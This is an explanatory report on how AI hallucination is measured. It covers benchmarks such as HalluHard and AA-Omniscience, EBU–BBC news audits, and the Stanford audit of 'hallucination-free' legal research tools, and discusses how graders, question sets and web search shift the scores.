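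Google's models also helped select the questions, which could have raised or lowered Gemini's scores. For the memory test, Gemini 2.5 Pro first searched the web for answers, and Cheng and colleagues dropped any question for which it didn't find an answer supported by Wikipedia. This might have removed some subjects on which Gemini is weak. For the search test, they instead removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. People who wrote the hardest questions also had to check that Gemini 1.5 couldn't solve them. If newer Gemini models share the strengths of these older ones, that selection puts them at a disadvantage.

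In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard for FACTS, a test Google controls. Any advantage that this control gives Gemini models was too small to keep Astra out of first place, but it may not be zero. If the grading added three points to every Gemini score, and Astra was really eight points better than the best Gemini model, Astra would still lead by five.

By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's first place at launch did not prove bias. To measure bias, a tester could give the same answers to graders from several developers and see whether the gap between Gemini and its rivals changes. Cheng and colleagues did this for memory with a mixed panel, but the search and image tests would need the same check. Changing the graders can't reveal a slant in the questions, so, as with SimpleQA Verified, readers also need to look at tests with other owners.

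### Conversations with required citations

Every test described so far ends after one answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested three-turn conversations in *HalluHard*. They wrote or collected 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model read the conversation and asked a follow-up question. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims in every answer.

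An automated judge extracts individual claims and searches the web for the cited sources. It opens the full text, including PDFs, when necessary. It then checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the second check with a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but its authors required answers that do not change over time. A checker that only confirmed the paper's existence, or read a short extract from a search page, could easily have passed the claim. Under this standard, a true statement attributed to the wrong source also counts as a hallucination.

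Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for invented packages and functions. A model might tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist, or to call "read_jsonl" from the data-analysis library pandas, which has no such function. The judge counts the whole response as a hallucination if it contains even one of these inventions.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the starting questions in each of the three citation fields and checked up to five claims per response. They ran all 200 coding questions. The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models with the best results.

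| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking did best without web search and Claude Opus 4.5 did best with it, so the top model can change with the setting even within one benchmark. The averages combine claim-level rates for three fields with a response-level rate for coding. They are useful for ranking models, but they don't show how likely a claim or a response is to contain an error.

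Search helped most with research and medical questions. It cut Claude's hallucination rate on medical guidelines by 56 points and GPT-5.2's by 25. The rate was slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Claude on coding, but both differences could be due to chance. A vendor that advertises web search as a cure for hallucination should therefore say what kinds of questions it tested.

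Search also fixes some errors better than others. On research questions, it reduced the share of Claude's claims with a false or incorrect reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still included something that the cited source didn't support. A reader who checks only that the sources exist would miss most of these.

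Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open PDF files, the format of many academic papers, and so couldn't check the details. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read. A student might be happy with that, but a scientist who needs the original paper might prefer to use a model that tries to read it, and to check the model's claims afterward.

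The judge appears fairly good at this work. It agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. But this comparison covered about 120 claims from ten responses, all on research questions, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge is on court opinions or clinical guidelines.

### How early errors affect later answers

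In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Each time the model answers, it receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. If it invents a court case in its first answer and the user asks what the judge decided, the model may treat the case as real and make up a ruling. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later, depending on the model.

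Repetition probably explains only part of the increase, since at least 80% of the incorrect references did not reappear. Some new errors may build on an old one without repeating its citation. Follow-up questions may also require finer details, which would be harder to get right even after a perfect first answer. An experiment could separate these causes by correcting the first answer in half of the conversations and comparing later errors between the two halves.

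In coding conversations, by contrast, hallucinations became less frequent in later turns. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing a specific function, which left the model less room to invent things. For legal, medical or research questions, however, it makes sense to check the first set of citations before asking anything that depends on them.

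The benchmark's results also don't fit a general rule that reasoning models hallucinate more. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with high reasoning effort, though low effort (28.8%) did better than medium (33.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did about as badly overall as its ordinary one. Reasoning may help a model reject a doubtful citation but also lead it to add unwanted conclusions to a summary, so a buyer can't assume that the best setting for legal research is also the best for summarizing documents.

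In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and research papers with obscure real ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the real ones. Their explanation is that training data contains traces of an obscure painting, enough to prompt a guess, but nothing about one that doesn't exist. A vendor that uses made-up names to demonstrate its model's caution is therefore using the easier test.

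Summaries of HalluHard's results can differ from the results themselves. The key findings listed on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* give a rate of about 30% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search, although GPT-5.2's average in the paper was 38.2%. Secondary accounts of the newer results disagree about whether search helped Claude Fable 5. Comparing the model's entries on the board with and without search would settle this, provided both come from the same judging method, which has changed since the paper.

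## Audits of news assistants and legal research tools

HalluHard tests models, but most people use products in which the model is only one part. A legal research tool, for example, may search the vendor's own library of court cases, pass some of them to another company's model, and add citations to the answer afterward. An audit tests the whole product, and experts judge the answers by hand.

Human experts can catch errors that an automated judge might miss, such as a summary that mistakes the losing side's argument for the court's decision. But expert grading is slow. In one audit of news answers, 271 journalists graded about 3,060 responses, and the results came out more than four months after the assistants answered.

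### News answers in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC describe that audit in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The main results exclude extra questions that some broadcasters added.

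Journalists graded each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They checked for inaccuracy, poor sourcing, opinion presented as fact, editorializing (adding a viewpoint that the source doesn't contain) and missing context. They rated each problem as minor or significant. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* treats the 45% as a measure of distortion, but that figure also includes answers that are true but badly sourced. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, while significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%. The 20% is therefore the figure to compare with a vendor's response-level error rate.

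| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, and with about 675 answers each, those rates are too close to rank. Gemini looks far worse than the others in this table on measures other than accuracy. Leaving it out would lower the overall rate from 45% to about 34%, so the headline figure doesn't describe the other assistants well.

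The wording of the prompts may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each broadcaster began its questions by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. When Canada's CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its explanation to CBC News but linked to five other organizations. Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable attributions in 54% of its answers, compared with no more than 4% for any other assistant. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded to the request by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. Someone who asks the same question without naming a broadcaster might see fewer false attributions. The request is a less convincing explanation for the 42% of Gemini's answers that had no direct link to any source.

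Many of the factual errors came from old information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. In another answer, it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. A closed-book test would not reveal failures in which the assistant finds a real page but presents its old information as current.

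The choice of topics also had a large effect. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could easily have moved the overall rate by several points. Adding more broadcasters wouldn't fix this, because they would ask about the same topics.

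Whether this choice made the assistants look better or worse is unclear. The organizers did not pick questions to make the assistants fail, but they had to settle the list well in advance, so it contained fewer breaking stories, which assistants handle badly. The rate for someone following an election night or an earthquake could be higher than 20%.

The journalists who graded the answers work for organizations with a stake in the result. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU wants regulators to act. CBC/Radio-Canada is also among the media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favoring one over another, but not from being strict with all of them. The organizers could have tested for this by including some answers written by journalists. Because they did not, the comparison between assistants is more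 trustworthy than the absolute rates.

Reuters asked the companies for comment on the findings, according to The News International. OpenAI could reasonably object that its product had changed. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test, but OpenAI had replaced it with a version of GPT-5 by October 16, five days before publication. Google had less reason to call its results out of date, because Gemini's free version still used 2.5 Flash.

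### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four assistants in December 2024. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of 362 answers then and in 37% of 237 answers in 2025. That 14-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about 8 points. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points.

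Even the larger fall doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which could have hidden some progress. The second round also had fewer questions about breaking stories, which could have made progress look greater than it was. To test a claim like OpenAI's 52.5% reduction, auditors would need to give the old and new versions the same questions at about the same time. They rarely can, because companies often withdraw the old version or move users off it before an audit begins.

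Assistants also refused fewer questions, with the refusal rate falling from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the full 2025 audit. The EBU and BBC cite a similar trend from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Because some questions that were once refused may now get wrong answers, people can see more errors even if the error rate among answers falls.

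After publishing the results, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, which by then was more than a year old and described a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had since replaced. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from about 7% the year before.

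Two smaller tests from August 2026 used newer products and came to different conclusions. NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The EBU and BBC had left Google's version out of their audit because it often didn't appear for news questions, so their 45% figure doesn't show how reliable such summaries are.

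Two days earlier, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles on the subject. One likely reason for the contrast is that false stories spread by governments tend to attract many rebuttals, while a new fake image may have only one or two. A vendor could truthfully cite the NPR result as evidence that its assistant resists misinformation, but that result doesn't show how the assistant handles an image posted the same day.

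### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Auditors who ask each question only once can't tell whether an assistant is always wrong about something or only occasionally. Full Fact addressed this in its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. It put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. People graded the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

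If a chatbot gives the wrong answer to one of these questions on one day in five, an auditor who asks once has an 80% chance of concluding that it knows the answer. An auditor who asks daily for 70 days would expect about 14 wrong answers and could see when they occurred. Errors scattered through the ten weeks would suggest chance, or search results that vary from day to day. A run of correct answers that ended on a particular date would suggest a product update or a change in the facts.

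Full Fact graded the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated policies or figures as current. Others described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, which could mislead someone about a benefit or a right.

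Full Fact describes clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", although the report's title suggests that answers often changed overnight. In one case, a model dropped a coherent answer altogether. Outdated answers and missing regional differences seem to have been more common. An assistant that gives the same outdated figure every day would do well on consistency but badly on timeliness, so repeating a question to check the answer would falsely reassure the user.

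Even with 70 answers to each question, the test covers only 22 things a person in Britain might ask. Full Fact published its questions and model answers in an appendix, so a developer could correct those 22 answers and nothing else. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year and could check for this by mixing new questions with the old ones.

### The legal tools sold as "hallucination-free"

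Some legal vendors' claims were much bolder than the developers' claims of percentage reductions. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI tool. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims.

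The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, prepared 202 legal queries and registered them with an outside body on March 22, 2024, before running the test. Registration prevents researchers from choosing queries after seeing which ones cause errors. The team had tried one query beforehand and later reworded a few others, but excluding the reworded ones changed the results little.

Eighty of the queries were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 were questions whose answers depended on the place or date, such as whether a particular federal court requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were requests for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. In one, the user wanted a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise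 reach a solar panel.

Magesh and colleagues judged whether each answer was correct and whether its citations supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key point. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete, because both leave the lawyer with work to do but don't mislead. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and properly cited.

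The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the rounded figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI but was far less useful. It searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers, so it often couldn't answer questions about case law. When it did give a complete answer, that answer was about twice as likely to contain a hallucination as one from Lexis+ AI.

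The sample of 202 queries was small but large enough to test an absolute claim. The margin of error is about 5 points for Lexis+ AI and 6.5 for Westlaw, so neither tool's error rate could plausibly be near zero. The audit could not have confirmed the claim, however, because a tool that made no errors on 202 queries could still have a true error rate as high as 1.5%, which is a serious risk for a firm that runs thousands of searches a year.

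These rates also don't measure how often lawyers encounter errors in ordinary work. Magesh and colleagues made the queries difficult on purpose, because lawyers most need research tools for difficult questions, and they say that only the vendors know what customers usually ask. A firm that mainly uses such a tool to find the text of a statute may see fewer errors. But trick questions don't account for all the hallucinations, since the tools did best on questions with false premises and worse on the kinds of questions that lawyers commonly research.

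### What the legal errors looked like

The tools' main problem was misrepresenting real cases rather than inventing them. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Because both citations led to real cases, a lawyer would have to read the case to discover the mistake.

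The two main tools tended to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, so Westlaw's tool often found the right material but misinterpreted it. A better underlying model would probably have helped Westlaw more, while Lexis+ AI needed a better search system. Vendors that advertise retrieval as the solution to hallucinations are addressing only one of these causes.

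Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be wrong. If each word carried the same independent risk of error, a 350-word Lexis+ AI answer would contain a hallucination about 26% of the time instead of 17%. On that rough assumption, length explains a little over half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

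Magesh and colleagues also ran the same queries on GPT-4, which hallucinated on 43% of them. This supports the modest claim that the legal tools made fewer errors than a general chatbot. It is weaker evidence that retrieval was the reason, because GPT-4 differed in more than its lack of search. The researchers told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have encouraged it to guess. GPT-4 also refused less often, and when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

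Expert graders don't always agree on what counts as a hallucination. When another grader independently assessed 48 of the answers, 85.4% of the verdicts matched, so about seven answers received a different label. That is good agreement for legal work, but it makes a difference of a few points between two tools hard to interpret. Grading disagreement is much less likely to explain the 16-point difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

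### Disputes over access and definitions

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool while the researchers were preparing their first results, so they began with Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. The latter was limited to practice guides, which arguably made it a poor substitute for Westlaw's main product. Thomson Reuters provided access after the first results came out, and the researchers tested the main product in late May 2024. It was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often.

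LexisNexis made its tool available, but its terms prohibit automated queries, so the researchers had to paste each question into the chat window by hand. This is one reason the sample is small. A vendor can therefore limit an audit's precision without refusing access. Some newer legal products were even harder for outsiders to obtain.

The vendors also used "hallucination" in narrower senses than the researchers did. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to reserve the word for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another used it for plausible answers that are "completely false". LexisNexis promised that its linked citations were free of hallucination, and later explained that "our promise is not perfection". If "free of hallucination" means only that each link leads to a real document, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet the promise.

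The narrow definition has some use, because a lawyer who files a brief with an invented case can face a fine, and links to real documents help prevent that. But LexisNexis's customers could easily have taken "hallucination-free" to mean that the cited case supports the answer. The 17% rate contradicts that broader reading but doesn't by itself refute the narrower one. Magesh and colleagues do, however, mention a separate report that Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025 in 2024.

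### How the marketing changed

In *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, June 2026), Damien Charlotin used archived web pages to trace what legal vendors had promised. LexisNexis originally titled a spring 2024 blog post "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". At the same address, the title now has "Trustworthy" in place of "Hallucination-Free", and the opening paragraph that repeated the claim is gone. The original wording survived on the company's Australian site.

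| Vendor | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | Linked citations are "hallucination-free" | Hallucinations are minimized or reduced |
| Casetext, bought by Thomson Reuters in 2023 | CoCounsel "does not make up facts" | CoCounsel reduces hallucinations, and users should verify everything |
| vLex | Vincent AI offers a safeguard against hallucination | "Trust but verify" |
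| UnlikelyAI | Hallucination-free AI | The phrase is gone, but the implication remains |

The record was more mixed than Charlotin had expected. He had thought he would find that vendors generally promised perfection and then retreated. Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations, but in the same article it told lawyers to check their sources. Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey, another legal AI company, had ever promised error-free output. Harvey published its own hallucination rate and, in October 2024, a benchmark on the subject.

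The archive covers only written marketing, and sales staff may have promised more in person. One lawyer who filed a brief with errors told the court that the vendor Eve had given assurances about its safeguards in presentations and training sessions. Another party had quoted LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" paragraph in court to explain why it relied on the tool. The attorney in that case had to pay a $3,500 fine.

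The timing fits the idea that the Stanford audit made absolute claims harder to defend, but it doesn't prove that the audit caused vendors to change their wording. Vendors were also learning from their customers and from lawyers' mistakes in court, and unsupported advertising can carry legal risks. The new wording is more honest but harder to check, because no single error can refute "trustworthy" or "reduces hallucinations" the way one bad citation refutes "hallucination-free".

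### Legal tools since 2024

The Stanford results are out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the researchers finished testing the first, and both companies have since added newer products. Charlotin, writing in LLRX, calls the audit "old and outdated" and thinks people who still cite it against vendors are foolish. Yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives legal research systems a hallucination rate of 17% to 33%, citing a 2025 article. The article's date makes the figures look newer than they are, since the tests took place between March and May 2024.

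Charlotin's expert impression that today's tools are much better is plausible, but he gives no new error rate. In HalluHard's more recent measurements, GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about a third of their legal claims even with web search. This shows that the problem had not disappeared. However, those models searched the open web instead of a legal publisher's library, and the rate counts claims instead of answers, so it could be too high or too low for the current Lexis and Westlaw products. Harvey's benchmark is closer to the work lawyers do, but the company designed it itself.

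Charlotin's database of legal decisions involving AI hallucinations contained 1,598 cases on June 9, 2026, including 1,115 in the United States and 59 in the United Kingdom, according to the Law Gazette (2026). The total can grow even if the tools are improving, because more lawyers use AI or more judges check citations. It also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to find. David Howorth of the document automation company Avvoka points out in the same article that a cited rule either exists or doesn't. Misinterpretations of real cases, the more typical error in the Stanford audit, are much less likely to be noticed.

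Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers are also increasingly naming the legal tools they blame for such errors. These accounts can alert a buyer to a problem with a tool, but they come from people with a strong reason to shift some of the blame. They also leave out the searches that went well, so a buyer can't calculate an error rate from them.

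A direct update of the 2024 audit would be fairly easy to design. Magesh and colleagues kept a random half of their dataset private for later auditors to use, and the tools' 2024 answers allow a comparison between versions on the same questions, which most audits lack. By the formula for two independent samples, detecting a fall in Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 17% would take about 110 queries per version. Detecting a fall from 17% to 8% for Lexis+ AI would take about 210 per version, slightly more than the whole dataset. Lawyers would first have to update the expected answers, since some of the law has changed since 2024, and the vendors would have to give auditors access to the tools.

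## How graders, question sets and settings move the numbers

A model's score can change while the model stays the same. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported a 50% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 5 on AA-Omniscience. On a later copy of the leaderboard, the rate works out to about 61%. In between, on August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the benchmark's grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

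### A new grader for the same questions

The 61% rate is calculated from two scores that Jackson and colleagues give on the later board, an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37. The difference between the scores is the 24% of responses that were wrong, and an accuracy of 61% means 39% were not fully correct. Dividing 24 by 39 gives 61.5%, but because the scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 65%. The August 6 change log lists no other change to AA-Omniscience, so the new grader is the most likely cause.

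Artificial Analysis called the effect on scores small because most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index. But the hallucination rate made up only 4% of the index at the time, so an 11-point rise in that rate would have lowered a model's overall score by less than half a point. A buyer watching only the overall score could easily miss such a rise.

The 11-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between two generations of the model. At launch, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Opus 5, 14 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, which puts the older model at 36%. Comparing that 36% with Opus 5's later 61% would show a rise of 25 points, almost half of it due to the grader.

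A more generous grader could have had the same effect as a stricter one, although a stricter one is the obvious explanation. The table shows two ways 100 responses could have produced a rate of 50% before the change.

| Per 100 responses | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the change | 61 | 24 | 15 | 61.5% |
| Before, if the new grader is stricter | 61 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 50% |
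| Before, if the new grader is more generous | 52 | 24 | 24 | 50% |

In the last row, the new grader accepts nine more answers as correct without marking any more as wrong. The rate still rises because its denominator excludes correct answers. This explanation has some support, since Artificial Analysis reported slightly higher scores overall and Claude Fable 5's net score rose from 40 in June to 43 on the later board. Opus 5's accuracy under the old grader would show which explanation fits better.

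Luna is the benchmark's third grader in less than a year. Artificial Analysis had already switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of 2026, after Google began retiring the older model. Any tester who grades with a commercial model will eventually have to replace it, so a long series of scores is likely to contain breaks like this one. HalluHard also changed its judging method in September 2026, so comparing its older and newer entries requires the same care.

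Leaderboards can also contain plain mistakes. A copy of the Artificial Analysis board from early 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.1 with a hallucination rate of 0%, although Artificial Analysis had reported 48% at launch. If the model had given no wrong answers, its net score would have equaled its accuracy, which was 36, instead of being 4.8. The zero probably came from missing data.

### How much graders disagree

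Cheng and colleagues' check of the graders for FACTS Grounding shows how two graders would judge the same responses, which the Opus 5 figures don't. GPT-5 would have passed about 64% of those responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 76%, so a vendor could gain about 12 points by choosing a different grader.

Both graders also make the differences between models look smaller. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*, the grader's catch rate minus its false alarm rate. That factor was 0.41 for GPT-5 (0.68 − 0.27) and 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.49 − 0.17). A true lead of ten points would look like about four points with GPT-5 as the grader and about three with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

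The measured differences are so small that even mild favoritism by the grader could change the order of the models. If GPT-5 passed OpenAI's responses four points more often than it should, that would hide a rival's true lead of ten points.

On some of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias toward a judge's own model family. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, one judge from the panel decides each check. If every judge gave its own family a six-point advantage, each of the three developers would gain about two points. Models from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek would gain nothing, because those developers have no judge on the panel.

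AA-Omniscience still uses a single grader, but the August change from a Google grader to an OpenAI one was a rough test for favoritism. If graders strongly favored models from their own family, OpenAI's models should have gained the most. Artificial Analysis found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained the most on the overall index, 2.7 points, and Claude Opus 5 stayed in first place. Three other parts of the update also affected the index, including new graders for two other tests, so this result is evidence only against a large bias.

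### Harder articles and cleaner questions

GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on Vectara's original set of articles and 15.1% on the current one, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 got worse. The new articles are longer and often more technical. When Vectara ran models from its old leaderboard on them, it found higher rates on both the longer and the more complex articles. Vectara also changed the prompt slightly, so the articles may not account for the whole rise.

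Vectara had good reason to make the test harder, because the top models' scores on the old leaderboard were close together. With 1,000 articles, GPT-5's rate of 1.4% had a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so it was hard to distinguish from a rate of 1% or 2%.

A different mix of articles can also change which model scores highest, for example when one model is better on easy articles and another on complex ones.

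| | Easy articles | Complex articles | Overall, if 90% are easy | Overall, if 50% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 28% | 4.6% | 15% |
| Model B | 6% | 18% | 7.2% | 12% |

Model A has the lower overall rate when 90% of the articles are easy, but Model B does when only half are. A company that summarizes equipment manuals should choose Model B whichever set the leaderboard uses.

Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 4.3% when Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience to v1.1. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, the revision removed easy and published questions, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models' net scores fell on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the dataset rather than to any decline in the models. Argon's improvement may also be due to the dataset.

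Removing easy questions can't explain Argon's lower hallucination rate, because that rate excludes correct answers. Dropping questions that Argon answered correctly would lower its accuracy but leave its hallucination rate unchanged.

Correcting faulty questions could explain some of it, and would help cautious models most. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, about the share of problem questions OpenAI's researchers estimated for SimpleQA. If a cautious model gives the true answer to half of these and abstains on the rest, the grader will wrongly mark 1.5% of all the model's responses as errors. That is a lot for Argon, whose wrong-answer share on v1.1 is 2.2%, but it would make little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, whose share is 22.1%.

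Even so, faulty questions on that scale would explain only about a quarter of the change. If Argon's accuracy was similar on both versions, its wrong-answer share fell from nearly 8% to about 2%. Argon may also abstain on more of the new questions because it can't answer them, and each abstention lowers the rate. Running Argon on only the questions the two versions share would help separate these causes.

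The revision also changed the order of two leading models. On the original version, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra, run at high effort, a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43. On v1.1, Fable 5.1 rose to 46 and placed third, while Astra was not in the top three. Astra's one-point lead could have been due to chance, so the new questions may have separated two models that were effectively tied.

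A model's rank also depends on which models the tester includes. On the original version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question. It is not among the three lowest on v1.1, where Argon has the lowest rate.

### Web search on and off

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 give an unusually clear measure of the effect of browsing, because the company ran several models on the same three sets of prompts with and without it. In one set, FActScore, the models write biographies and are scored on the share of claims that are false. The table gives the error rates from OpenAI's two charts.

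| Model | Biographies without browsing | Biographies with browsing | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 73% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 86% |

Browsing reduced errors by about three-quarters for both gpt-5-thinking and o3, or 2.7 fewer false claims per hundred for gpt-5-thinking and 18.5 fewer for o3. A company still using o3 without search would have gained more by turning on browsing than by switching to most new models, although switching to gpt-5-thinking without browsing would have reduced errors slightly more.

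Browsing also reversed the order of o3 and o4-mini. The smaller o4-mini made many more errors from memory but slightly fewer with browsing. This may be because a small model stores fewer facts about people but can copy a birthplace from a web page as well as a large one. A buyer who compared the two only on answers from memory could have picked the worse model for a product with search.

The benefit of browsing also depends on the subject. LongFact-Concepts, another of the three sets, tests long answers about general concepts. In OpenAI's charts, browsing lowered gpt-5-thinking's error rate on this set from 1.1% to 0.7% and o3's from 5.9% to 4.5%. These reductions of 36% and 24% are much smaller than those for biographies. General concepts appear in many texts, so a model can probably reproduce them from training more accurately than the details of one person's life.

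Without browsing, gpt-5-main had a higher error rate on biographies than the older GPT-4o (6.9% versus 5.6%). With browsing, it did better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic. The two tests also used different prompts, so browsing may not explain the reversal. Either way, the claim "GPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o" is incomplete without the test and the setting.

### Reasoning effort

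Extra reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned. It may help the model recall a fact or detect its own uncertainty, but it could also make the model more likely to guess. On AA-Omniscience, the differences between neighboring effort settings are small and vary in direction.

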